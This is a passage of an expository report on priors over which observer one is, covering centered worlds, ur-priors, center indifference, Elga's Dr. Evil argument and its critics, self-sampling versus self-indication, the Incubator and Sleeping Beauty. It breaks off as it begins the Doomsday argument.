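# Priors over which observer you are, among beings with different bodies and under different laws of physics

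## What it means to have a prior about which observer you are

A prior over observers is a set of probabilities for the different beings you might be, assigned before you consider anything you know about which one you are. Philosophers and cosmologists need such priors to compare theories that differ on which observers exist. One theory may imply that the universe is full of creatures shaped like humans, another that it is filled mostly with creatures of other shapes, and a third that there are many regions with different laws of physics, most of them hostile to life. You have one body, at one place and time, under one set of laws. To work out whether this favors any of the theories, you need to know how probable each theory makes it that you would find yourself in that position.

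The philosophers Dorr and Arntzenius give an everyday case in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016). You and 20 friends have booked all 21 rooms of a hotel. You remember reading that either all but one of the rooms are red or only one is, but you cannot recall which, and you think the two about equally likely. On arrival everyone picks a room at random, and yours is red.

By Bayes's theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after you see some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If 20 of the 21 rooms are red, the probability that your room is red is 20/21. If only one is, the probability is 1/21. The ratio is 20, so seeing that your room is red turns even odds into odds of 20 to 1. Your credence (how strongly you believe something, on a scale from 0 to 1) that you are in the mostly red hotel rises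 from 1/2 to 20/21, or about 95 percent.

If you had described your evidence as "someone is in a red room", it would have probability 1 on both hypotheses, because in either hotel every room is occupied and at least one is red. The ratio would be 1 and your credence would stay at 1/2, which seems plainly wrong. A guest alone in the hotel who picked a room at random and found it red would conclude that most of the rooms were red, and it is hard to see why having 20 friends in other rooms should change that.

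Some philosophers nevertheless hold that only evidence of the "someone" form bears on what the world is like, a view Michael Titelbaum has labeled the relevance-limiting thesis. They can point out that "someone is in a red room" leaves out most of what you know, which is that someone is in a red room with exactly this pattern of light and shade, these sounds and these memories. In a small world, anyone fitting so detailed a description is unlikely, but about 20 times likelier if 20 people are in red rooms than if one is. This reasoning gives the right answer, but it relies on details unrelated to the color of the rooms.

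Dorr and Arntzenius reply with a case where the population is too large for this repair. On each of two theories, the universe contains a vast but finite number of people, but a physical constant is 34.31 on one theory and 34.59 on the other. Many people run an experiment that measures the constant fairly reliably. About 1 in 20 of them read 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1 in 1,000 do if the second is. You run the experiment and read 34.31. If the probability of your own reading matches these proportions, the result favors the 34.31 theory by a factor of 50. (Dorr and Arntzenius print a factor of twenty, apparently a slip.) But with enough people, someone with your exact surroundings and memories will almost certainly read 34.31 on either theory, so learning only that someone did favors neither. Anyone who admits only this kind of evidence could not test theories of very large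 universes by experiment. Radford Neal, who defends the thesis, proposes ignoring the possibility that the population is that large. Dorr and Arntzenius call this unreasonable, and it does look like an assumption made to save the rule.

### Worlds, centers and observer-moments

The hotel example involves two kinds of claim. A qualitative proposition describes what the world contains without identifying which part of it is you, such as "there is a 21-room hotel with 20 red rooms". A self-locating proposition is about who, where or when you are, such as "I am in a red room". In this report, a world is a complete way reality could be, with its whole past and future. In *Against Self-Location*, the philosopher of physics Adlam (2024) counts an entire multiverse as a single world, because its universes usually have causal links or common causes, and the rest of this report does the same. "Which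 universe of the multiverse am I in?" is therefore a question about your place within one world.

We can represent any qualitative proposition as the set of worlds where it is true, but we can't do this for "I am in a red room", which is true of some inhabitants of a world and false of others. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that such beliefs are real and that no amount of qualitative knowledge can replace them. In an example he borrowed from John Perry, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. He can use what he reads to narrow down which world he inhabits, but he cannot learn from it alone that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on floor six.

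Lingens might still be ignorant of some qualitative fact that would help, so Lewis added a case that rules this out. Two gods share a world and know every proposition that is true in it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna. The other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. A god who found out would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

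To represent what the gods lack, Lewis borrowed a device from W. V. Quine. Quine had asked what a cat wants when a dog chases it toward a roof. A world may contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, so the cat cannot simply want or fear that world. Quine suggested pairing each world with a marked point inside it. The cat then wants the pairs whose point lies in a cat on a roof. These pairs are called centered worlds, and Lewis noted that the mark could be an inhabitant instead of a point in space and time. More recent authors usually specify the time separately. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2021), for example, defines a center as an agent, a time and a world taken together. A center is thus a position somebody might occupy, and a self-locating proposition is a set of centers.

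The time matters because people can lose track of it. Lewis imagines an insomniac who knows he will lie awake all night and wonders at 3:49 what time it is. He knows who he is and what his whole life looks like. The ignorance belongs to a brief stretch of him, which he cannot tell apart from the other stretches of the same night. For this reason, much of the literature counts observer-moments, short stretches of one observer's experience, instead of whole observers.

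Lewis thought the theory of rational belief and choice needed very little change once centers replaced worlds. Each center has a probability, and your credence in any claim is the total probability of the centers where it is true. This rule does not determine what those probabilities should be.

### The ur-prior

In the hotel, you had a credence of 1/2 before you saw your room, based on the brochure. You had no similar credence about having a human body or living under these laws of physics, because there was no earlier time when you considered these questions without knowing the answers.

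The usual remedy is an ur-prior: a probability assignment over all centers that takes no evidence for granted, including evidence about who you are. Your rational credences at any moment are then what the ur-prior yields when you condition it on your total evidence at that moment. In symbols, if E is everything you now have as evidence, your credence in a claim A should be

Pr(A given E) = Pr(A and E) / Pr(E).

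Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, call this a time-slice theory of rationality because your earlier beliefs play no part in the calculation. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, notes that authors understand the rule in different ways and that their versions solve different problems.

An ur-prior is a way of recording how strongly different pieces of evidence support different theories. Dorr and Arntzenius claim only that a rational person's credences can be represented as the result of conditioning some such function. She need not have the function in her head or ever have held it as her opinion. Isaacs and colleagues point out that an ur-prior leaves open whether there is life, or any complex matter at all, and that it is hard to make sense of an agent, even an idealized one, in such a condition.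 Asking how probable a human body was "before" you knew you had one therefore means asking how strongly having one supports some theories over others.

The ur-prior is also useful in practice. It lets you ask whether evidence you have had all your life, such as the number of your toes, confirms a theory that somebody proposed last week. The evidence confirms the theory if the theory is more probable in the ur-prior given that evidence than without it. The ur-prior also helps with forgetting. A rule that only adds new evidence to old credences has no step for losing information, but you can condition the ur-prior afresh on whatever information you have left. You can do the same to update a belief such as "it is Monday", which you may know for certain and which stops being true overnight.

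Nobody can list everything they know, but Dorr and Arntzenius give a condition under which part of your evidence can stand in for the whole. When you compare two hypotheses, you may use that part alone if the rest of your evidence is equally probable on both, given that part. In the hotel, you knew more than "My room is red", but the view from your window and the song in your head are equally probable whether you are the only guest in a red room or one of twenty, so the color of the room is enough. The condition is harder to check in cosmology. Your evidence about your own body is very detailed, and anyone who reasons from "I am an observer" alone assumes that all their other evidence is equally probable on each theory, given that they are an observer.

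### What the ur-prior has to settle

The probability of a center splits into two factors:

Pr(center) = Pr(world) × Pr(center given world).

The prior probability that you occupy a given position in a given world is the probability that the world is the actual one, multiplied by the share of that probability assigned to the position. A world's probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the positions in it. Conditioning on your evidence rules out the positions that don't fit it and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 1. The odds of one world against another are therefore multiplied by the total share that fits your evidence in the first world, divided by the total share that fits it in the second.

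Isaacs and colleagues adapt a case from Ruth Weintraub that illustrates the formula. There will be exactly three people. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them will see a red light and two will see green. If it lands tails, two will see red and one will see green. You see red. If each world has probability 1/2, divided equally among its three people, every center has probability 1/6. One center with a red light is in the heads world and two are in the tails world, so your credence in tails becomes 2/3. Isaacs and colleagues think this is clearly right. But the result depends on how each world's probability is divided among its people, and the axioms of probability also permit unequal divisions. If the one person who sees red under heads had half of that world's probability, and the two who see red under tails each had a quarter of theirs, your credence in tails would stay at 1/2.

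Nobody disputes the formula, which is a theorem of probability, but people disagree about whether to fix the worlds' probabilities first. Isaacs and colleagues mostly start with probabilities for qualitative claims, guided where possible by physical chances, and then distribute them over centers. Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, objects to special rules for self-locating information. He holds that all ordinary evidence is perspectival, since we perceive how things are here and now, and that a prior should be about centers from the start. The worlds' probabilities are then sums over their centers, and these sums are not guaranteed to match the physical chances.

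Either way, someone has to choose how to divide a world's probability among its centers. The most popular proposal, center indifference, divides it equally. The hotel example supports this less than it may seem to, because a physical process, your friends' random choice of rooms, put you where you were, and each possible outcome of that choice is a different world. Adlam calls this kind of uncertainty superficially self-locating. In pure self-locating uncertainty, all the candidates are in the same world. In her example of the pure kind, taken from Adam Elga, a man who believes he is Dr Evil gets a credible message that an exact mental duplicate of Dr Evil now exists. He does not know which of the two he is, and no process placed him in one body or the other, so there is no objective chance for his credence to match. Adlam concludes that rationality may fix the probabilities of whole worlds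 but never how to divide a world's probability among its centers. Even if one rejects that conclusion, equal division in the pure case needs an argument that random room choice cannot supply.

The shares may also add up to less than the world's probability. If the prior allows that a world is actual and you are nobody in it, the probability of that case goes to what Isaacs and colleagues call a null center. The size of this part affects how worlds with different populations compare. Schwarz finds the null center implausible as an account of rational priors and asks instead whether the prior should also cover uninhabited places.

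A prior over which observer you are also depends on which beings have centers. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine looking in a mirror and seeing two arms and two legs. If differently shaped aliens are among the beings you might have been, this is evidence against a theory with a multitude of them, at least when humans make up a smaller fraction of all observers on that theory than on its rivals. Rejecting the theory on that ground would seem foolish, since a telescope looks like a better way to check for aliens. If the aliens are not among the beings you might have been, their number doesn't affect what you should expect to see. Which case applies depends on the meaning of "observer", which Dorr and Arntzenius deliberately leave open.

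They also leave open how to measure the length of an observer's life, mentioning physical time, subjective time, and the complexity of the changes in the observer's physical state as candidates. An example in Dorr's *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief* (2008) shows that the choice can matter. You spend six seconds in a room with a digital clock. During either the first or the last second, a field that you cannot detect makes every physical process in the room, including those in your brain, run five times faster. Suppose the clock starts at 0 and you give equal shares of credence to equal stretches of physical time. If the field came first, the clock shows 5 for a whole second. If it came last, the clock shows 5 for only a fifth of a second. On seeing a 5, you should then become five times as confident that the field came first as that it came last. This is absurd, because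 your thoughts and the clock stay in step in the same way on both hypotheses. Dorr instead measures by what Lewis called personal time, which keeps pace with the processes in the person. The discrepancy is noticeable in this example because both hypotheses share a physical second. Two worlds with different laws may have no common unit of time, and perhaps none of size or complexity either, so a prior that covers both needs some other way to put their centers on one scale.

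## Dividing a world's probability equally among its observers

Center indifference has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, which Dogramaci and colleagues state as a constraint on the ur-prior, any two centers c1 and c2 in the same world satisfy

Pr(c1) = Pr(c2).

Weak center indifference requires two observers in the same world to have equal probability only when they have the same evidence. Suppose a world contains a woman, an exact mental duplicate of her, and an alien with eight arms, each of whom exists for a single moment. Strong center indifference gives each of them a third of the world's probability. Weak center indifference gives the woman and her duplicate equal shares but allows the alien any share, including zero.

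The choice between the two forms affects what people can learn about the world. In the case of the three people and the colored lights, one sees red if the coin lands heads and two do if it lands tails, while the others see green. Suppose that any two people who see the same color also have the same evidence in every other respect. The table adds a third way of dividing each world's probability to the two already described:

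| Share of the one who sees red (heads) | Share of each who sees green (heads) | Share of each who sees red (tails) | Share of the one who sees green (tails) | Credence in tails on seeing red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/10 | 9/20 | 9/20 | 1/10 | 9/10 |

All three rows satisfy weak center indifference, but only the top row satisfies the strong form. A human and an alien have different evidence, since each can see its own body, so weak center indifference doesn't limit their relative shares. It therefore doesn't by itself determine what you should conclude from having a human body. Dogramaci and colleagues note that it even allows a prior of zero for being a brain in a vat, as long as no ordinary person in the same world has exactly the brain's experiences.

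The best-known argument for equal shares supports only the weak form. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga calls two centers similar if they are in the same world and the people at them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. He argues that similar centers deserve equal credence. He thinks it would be absurd to extend this to indistinguishable centers in different worlds, because you would then have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world as that you are where you seem to be.

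Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, finds two gaps in this wording. One is that a center specifies everything about a world, including the exact value of every continuous quantity. He imagines a chemist, Leslie, who knows that she will wake twice in the night and be unable to tell the two awakenings apart. She also knows that the half-life of a new element lies between one and two nanoseconds, but she gives each exact value zero credence. She therefore gives every center zero credence, and so satisfies the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second awakening. Weatherson suggests applying indifference to broader properties, such as "this is the first awakening" and "this is the second", when every world that contains one also contains the other.

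The other gap concerns what counts as indistinguishable. In one example, a thousand duplicates of a student named Dakota sit in cells whose colors run from green through blue, red and yellow back to green, so gradually that nobody can tell a cell from its neighbor. If each pair of neighbors deserves equal credence, then all the cells do, and a Dakota who can see that her walls are green should think she is just as likely to be in a particular red cell as in a particular green one. Weatherson repairs this by calling two centers similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same centers. Both repairs seem to keep what Elga wanted.

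### A coin, a duplicate and a coma

In the Dr. Evil story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth, and the message about the duplicate includes a threat that his enemies will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender. He defends the figure of one half with a simpler case about a character named Al.

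While Al sleeps, researchers create a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment. The next morning both wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance, so he is unsure only whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga then adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night. They duplicate Al whatever the result, so his credence that he is Al should be the same with the coin as without it.

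With the coin, Al could be at any of four centers. Let HA be his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, and HD his credence that it landed heads and he is the duplicate. TA and TD are the matching credences for tails. Elga relies on three premises:

- **Chance premise:** HA + HD = 0.1. Al knew that heads had a 10% chance, and waking up tells him nothing about the toss.
- **Irrelevance premise:** HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1. If Al learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the duplication happens in the same way on either result.
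- **Coma premise:** HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1. Suppose Al learned that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. His credence in heads should still be 10%.

Equal credence follows by algebra. The fractions in the irrelevance premise and the coma premise are equal and have the same numerator, so their denominators are equal, which gives TA = TD. The two tails credences add up to 0.9, so each is 0.45. Substituting TA = 0.45 into the irrelevance premise gives HA = 0.05, and the chance premise then gives HD = 0.05. Al's credence that he is Al is HA + TA = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5.

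Elga regards only the coma premise as controversial, and he supports it with another version of the story. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, which is the information in the coma premise. For readers who doubt that the two situations match, Elga describes a version where both wake and the researchers put one of them into a coma five minutes later. He then shortens the delay to zero.

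Elga argues that the person who wakes should assign a 10% probability to heads. Al knew the chance of heads before he fell asleep, and on waking he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss, because someone was going to wake in this state however the coin landed.

An obvious objection is that the person who wakes remembers being Al, and should trust those memories and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that this would entitle Al to wake up and announce with relief that he had made it. But Al could work out the night before that whoever woke, even a mistaken duplicate, would feel entitled to the same relief. Knowing this should undermine the memories as evidence. Elga also rejects a compromise, which he credits to Jim Pryor, in which the memories keep some force and raise the credence in heads slightly above 10%.

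Elga extends the result to other cases by taking any two similar centers, supposing that you are at one of them, and adding a coin. But the argument does not extend to centers with different evidence. If the duplicate had eight arms, whoever woke could tell from their own body how the coin had landed. Nobody would wake up not knowing the result, which is the situation the coma story uses to support its premise.

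### The disputed premise

Weatherson accepts the chance premise and agrees that the coma story is the right test of the coma premise. He has doubts about the irrelevance premise but does not pursue them. He disputes the claim that Al's credence in heads should still be 10% when Al wakes in the coma story.

Weatherson's objection relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that he takes from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A claim is risky if you have good reason to give it a particular probability, as with a number on a fair roulette wheel. It is uncertain if you have no such reason, as with the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson represents uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one, so your credence in an uncertain claim covers a range. He thinks "I am Al" is uncertain. In the coma story, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and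 only if he is Al, so his uncertainty about who he is makes the coin's result uncertain too.

He supports this with a case about a six-horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane knows how Mack bets but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that the die landed 2 was exactly 1/6, and now it must equal whatever credence she had that horse 2 would win, however vague that was.

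We can work out how far the same thing would affect Al. Let a be his credence that he is Al in the story where both wake. If the coin is independent of who he is, his credence in heads on waking in the coma story is

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This equals 10% when a is 1/2. One range Weatherson suggests for such cases is 0.2 to 0.8, which would put the credence in heads between about 3% and 31%. He points out that this treats Al and the duplicate alike, since "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" have the same range. So you can treat duplicates symmetrically without giving each the same probability. With more than two candidates, this requires the whole set of probability functions to stay the same when the candidates swap places.

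Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, use the same formula but let Al have a single precise credence. They object that Elga's reasoning is circular. If Al is 90% confident that he is Al, waking in the coma story should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if Al started with equal credences about who he is, which is what Elga set out to prove. They also dispute Elga's claim that Al has neither gained nor lost relevant information. Al was sure who he was before he slept, but now he is unsure and knows that his identity matches the result of the toss.

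Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that the argument is not circular if people find the coma premise credible without already believing in indifference. They agree, but say that they don't find the premise credible on its own. They still think equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favor either candidate.

Given the other two premises, the coma premise is equivalent to equal credence, but it may be easier to believe. Someone who is 90% confident of being Al has to say that whoever wakes should be 50% confident of heads, and that everyone could know this in advance, even though the coin has a 10% chance of heads. Weatherson avoids that result, but he has to say that a night's sleep can turn a precise opinion about a coin into a vague one. His horse race example shows that this can happen, but there Jane doesn't know which horses are faster. Al already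 knows what happened to the original and to the duplicate, and nothing he can detect favors either. Weatherson would reply that Al may not know whether his memories are evidence that he is Al, or whether some passing thought on waking is more probable for one of them than for the other.

### Infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson has a separate objection for infinite populations. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and writes a serial number on each one's left leg in ink she cannot see, starting with 0 for the original. If Morgan gives every number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, because infinitely many copies of any positive number add up to more than 1. Yet she is certain she has some number, so her credences violate countable additivity, the principle that the probability that one of a countable list of mutually exclusive claims is true equals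 the sum of their probabilities.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was willing to give up countable additivity to allow even distributions like Morgan's. Weatherson shows the problem with this by adding a second number. Morgan is now immortal, and every fifty years Dr. Evil wipes her memory and writes on her right leg how many times he has done so. She considers the claim that her left number is at least as large as her right number. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers would make the claim true and infinitely many would make it false, so its probability is 0. If the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers would make the claim false and infinitely many would make it true, so its probability is 1. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so Morgan can conclude that the claim is almost certainly false or almost certainly true, depending on which leg she starts with.

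The same kind of problem can arise without an actual infinity. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both. He keeps doubling the number of new duplicates until a six comes up. Whichever Odysseus you are, the die about to be rolled for you has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on six. But however many rolls it takes, more than half of all the Odysseuses are tortured: 1 of 1 if the process ends after one roll, 2 of 3 after two, and 4 of 7 after three. There would be infinitely many duplicates only if a six never came up, which has probability zero. Weatherson admits that cases like these do not refute indifference outright. But they do show that anyone who accepts it for infinite populations has to give up a natural rule of inference: if one possibility on a list must be true, and a claim has the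 same probability given each of them, then the claim has that probability.

### Equal shares of observer-time

Dorr and Arntzenius restrict their own principle to hypotheses on which the total length of all observers' lives is finite and greater than zero. They call it PROPORTION. For any such hypothesis H about what the world contains, and any qualitative property F,

Pr(I am F given H) = expected share of observer-time that is F, given H.

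If a hypothesis makes it equally likely that blue-eyed observers account for 1/2 or 1/10 of all observer-time, your prior for having blue eyes, given that hypothesis, is the average, 30%. Because the principle covers every qualitative property, it applies to observers with different evidence. It is therefore a version of strong center indifference that gives equal shares to equal stretches of life instead of whole lives, so an observer who lives twice as long as another gets twice the share.

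In these cases, PROPORTION also fixes the probability of every self-locating claim once you have probabilities for claims about what the world contains. Dorr and Arntzenius present it as a precise form of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a suitable reference class. Their version has no separate reference class, so whom to include depends on what counts as an observer.

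PROPORTION requires only that your prior for each property match its expected share. Dorr and Arntzenius warn against summing up ideas like this, as people often do, by saying that we should expect to be typical. Everyone has some properties that most observers lack, so if being typical means having only common properties, you should expect not to be typical.

In the case of the physical constant, called Measuring a Parameter, 1 in 20 experimenters get a reading of 34.31 on one theory and 1 in 1,000 do on the other. Suppose that on both theories people who have done the experiment account for 1% of observer-time, and that people do it at about the same stage of life. Under PROPORTION, the prior that you have done the experiment and read 34.31 is 1% of 1/20, or 1 in 2,000, on the first theory and 1% of 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, on the second. The ratio is again 50, so even odds become 50 to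 1 in favor of the first theory, a credence of about 98%.

The 1% cancels only because it is the same under both theories. If experimenters took up twice as much observer-time under the rival theory, the ratio would fall to 25. Anyone who uses PROPORTION to compare theories therefore has to know what each theory implies about the rest of the population as well as about the experiment.

Weak center indifference does not give the factor of 50 by itself, because people who read different values have different evidence. But suppose all the experimenters were in exactly the same state just before the result appeared. Each could then have given equal credence to being any of them, assigned a probability of 1/20 or 1/1,000 to a reading of 34.31, and updated on what she saw. The weak form is therefore more useful in a laboratory than it first appears. It helps less when you reason from the kind of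 body you have, because you and the aliens never had the same evidence.

### Counting who gets it right

In *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) defend treating observers equally by pointing to the results of doing so. They propose that an observer should calculate probabilities as if she had been picked at random from all the observers at an instant who, according to the theory being tested, share her subjective state. Her subjective state is everything she believes about herself and her surroundings.

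In their example, a theory allows two universes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. In the first, one observer is in your state and will have a heart attack within a day. In the second, two observers are in your state and one of them will have a heart attack within a day. In a long list of N universes drawn with these probabilities, about N/3 + 4N/3 = 5N/3 observers are in your state, and about N/3 + 2N/3 = N of them will have a heart attack. Your probability of having one is therefore 3/5.

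Within each universe, this is weak center indifference, but the calculation also gives extra weight to universes with more observers in your state. If these were the only observers and lived equally long, PROPORTION would give 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 instead.

To argue for equal treatment within one universe, Azhar and colleagues borrow a story from the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin. Everyone at a conference wears a hat, and 80% of the hats are white. Each person can see every hat except their own and has to bet £100 on its color. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% of them win, compared with about half if they bet at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7% of those who always bet on white will be ahead.

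They also model many observers measuring the same quantity with a random error of 1%. Some assume they are typical and take their readings at face value. Others assume they are atypical and that their readings will tend to be 10% too high, so they correct for this. The probability that an observer's best estimate falls within 2% of the truth is 0.95 for the first group and about 3 in a million billion for the second.

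The measurement model gives less support to indifference than these numbers suggest. Its errors come from the experiment, and the theory gives their probabilities. An observer alone in her universe would do just as badly if she corrected for a bias her instrument did not have, and she could see the mistake without comparing herself to anyone.

Suppose someone makes five clones of a sleeping person, kills the original, and puts the clones in rooms numbered in the order of their creation. Each clone also gets a random number from 1 to 5, and none of them knows either of his numbers. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki have called it a fallacy to reason as if a physical process had selected us at random when there is no evidence of one. On that view, a clone may assign a probability of 1/5 to each possible value of his random number, but he has no similar basis for doing so with his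 room number.

Azhar and colleagues reply that betting on either number gives the same results. Suppose the experimenter repeats the cloning on every clone, for 100 rounds in all, and the clones bet in each round, winning $10 for a correct guess and losing $1 for a wrong one. After the last round, 99.77% of the clones have made money, whichever number they bet on. If the experimenter labeled the two lists of numbers X and Y, the clones could not work out which was random even by pooling all their records.

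This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a random process could justify the probabilities. But it measures success by the fraction of clones who end up ahead, which counts each clone equally. To get from "few clones lose" to "I will probably not lose", a clone has to assume the principle in dispute, that his chance of being one of the losers is no greater than their share of all the clones.

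In the hat example, the answer depends on how much weight each person gets. Bets at even odds show only that credence in white should be above 1/2. We can get an exact figure by giving everyone the same credence in having a white hat and scoring each person by the squared difference between that credence and the truth (1 for a white hat, 0 for a black one). With everyone weighted equally, the average score is lowest, and therefore best, when the credence is 80%. But if there are 100 people and each black hat counts ten times as much as a white one, the 80 white hats have a total weight of 80 and the 20 black hats 200. The best credence in white is then the white hats' share of the total weight, 80/280, or about 29%.

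Azhar and colleagues also favor equal weights because nothing in the physical description of the clones makes any one of them special. They warn that if we could choose weights freely, we could protect almost any theory of a very large universe from refutation by putting most of the weight on the rare observers who see what we see. This is a strong reason to constrain the weights, but it does not show that they must be equal.

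Equal weights are a sensible default for perfect duplicates because they don't differ in any relevant way. The strong form needs more justification. If we score the three people who see colored lights and count each once, the best credence in tails on seeing red is 2/3, as in the top row of the table. If we weight them by the shares in the second row, it is 1/2. People who see red differ from people who see green, and humans differ from aliens far more, so a defender of equal shares has to argue that these differences should not affect the prior.

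## Comparing worlds that contain different numbers of observers

Center indifference divides a world's probability equally among its observers, but it doesn't determine how shares in different worlds compare. Suppose one world contains a single observer, another contains a hundred, and the two worlds are equally probable. The lone observer could have as much prior probability as the hundred have together, or only as much as each of them has. These answers correspond to the two best-known rules of anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that you are an observer in it.

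Isaacs and colleagues state both rules as formulas for the share of a world's probability that goes to one observer. Let c be the center of an observer in a world w that contains n observers. Under self-sampling,

Pr(c given w) = 1/n.

The observers take up the whole of the world's probability. The null center, the case in which you are nobody in that world, gets nothing unless the world is empty. Under self-indication,

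Pr(c given w) = 1/N,

where N is the number of observers in the most populous world you are considering. Each observer gets the same share whatever the population, and the null center gets the remainder, (N − n)/N.

Finding that you exist rules out the null centers. Under self-sampling, this eliminates empty worlds and leaves the odds among the remaining worlds unchanged. Under self-indication, it multiplies the odds between two worlds by the ratio of their populations.

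Isaacs and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to avoid a prior probability of being nobody. A fair draw from three cards decides whether there will be no people, one person or two. The world with no people should have a prior probability of 1/3. Since it contains no observers, that probability has to go to a null center, the possibility that this world is actual and you are nobody in it. Self-indication goes further and puts null centers in worlds that do contain people. The draw doesn't determine the probabilities of those null centers, because physical chance isn't defined for the claim that exactly one person exists and it isn't you.

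### The Incubator and Sleeping Beauty

Dorr and Arntzenius discuss a case of Bostrom's in which the two rules give different answers. In a dungeon with 100 numbered cells, a machine called the incubator creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine stops. If it lands heads, the machine creates one observer in each of the other 99 cells. The numbers are on the outside of the cells, where the occupants can't see them. Everyone knows the setup and lives equally long. You wake in a cell, and later you step out and see that it is cell 1.

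| | Each of the 100 centers after heads | The one center after tails | Null center after tails | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads after seeing "cell 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/200 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Self-indication | 1/200 | 1/200 | 99/200 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under self-sampling, waking doesn't change your credence in heads. Seeing the number leaves one center after heads, with probability 1/200, and one after tails, with probability 100/200, so your credence in heads falls to 1/101. Under self-indication, waking rules out the null center and leaves 100 equally likely centers after heads and one after tails. Seeing the number then leaves one center after each outcome, so your credence in heads is 1/2.

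Some people want to give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after learning that they are in cell 1. Dorr and Arntzenius find this hard to take seriously, because tails guarantees that you are in cell 1, while on heads you could be in any of the cells. Learning that you are in cell 1 should therefore count strongly for tails. If, given heads, you think you are equally likely to be any of the occupants, learning this divides the odds of heads by 100, whatever they were before. A compromise doesn't help much either, since someone who wakes with odds of 10 to 1 for heads ends up with odds of 10 to 1 against.

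The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure, with days in place of people. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then erase her memory of that day. They wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. The question is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

Dogramaci and colleagues model self-indication here with four centers, each with probability 1/4: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails, and a null center in the heads world. When Beauty wakes, she can rule out the null center, so her credence in heads is 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence rises to 1/2. Under self-sampling, the Monday after heads has probability 1/2 and the two days after tails have 1/4 each. Her credence in heads is then 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. Philosophers call people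 who answer 1/3 to the original question thirders and those who answer 1/2 halfers.

The mathematician Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, shows that no way of assigning probabilities keeps everything one might want in such cases. He imagines a row of cells, some of them occupied, and an outsider with a telephone. Apart from a technical condition about events of probability zero, he considers three principles:

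- **Indifference:** an occupant who learns which cells are occupied thinks she is equally likely to be in any of them.
- **Equivalent information:** if the outsider calls a particular cell and the occupant answers, the two have the same credences about the coin.
- **Chance:** an occupant's credences about the coin on waking match the physical chances, given that there is at least one occupant.

Barlow proves that these can hold together only when the number of occupants, if there are any, is fixed in advance. Giving up the chance principle leaves only the thirder's assignment. Keeping the chance principle along with indifference allows the halfer's assignment.

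In the Incubator, the outsider calls cell 1. Somebody would have answered however the coin landed, so the outsider's credence in heads stays at 1/2. Under self-sampling, the occupant learns from the call that she is in cell 1, and her credence in heads falls to 1/101. However long the two talk, they will find no further fact to exchange. A self-sampler has to reply that "I am in cell 1" and "cell 1 is occupied" are different pieces of information. Barlow acknowledges that the two are asymmetric, since you can be in only one cell but many cells can be occupied.

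### Doomsday and coins nobody has tossed

The Doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie has defended at length, applies the reasoning of cell 1 to human history. You know that you are among roughly the first 110 billion people. If humanity has a long future, that position is very early, so it is evidence for a short future.

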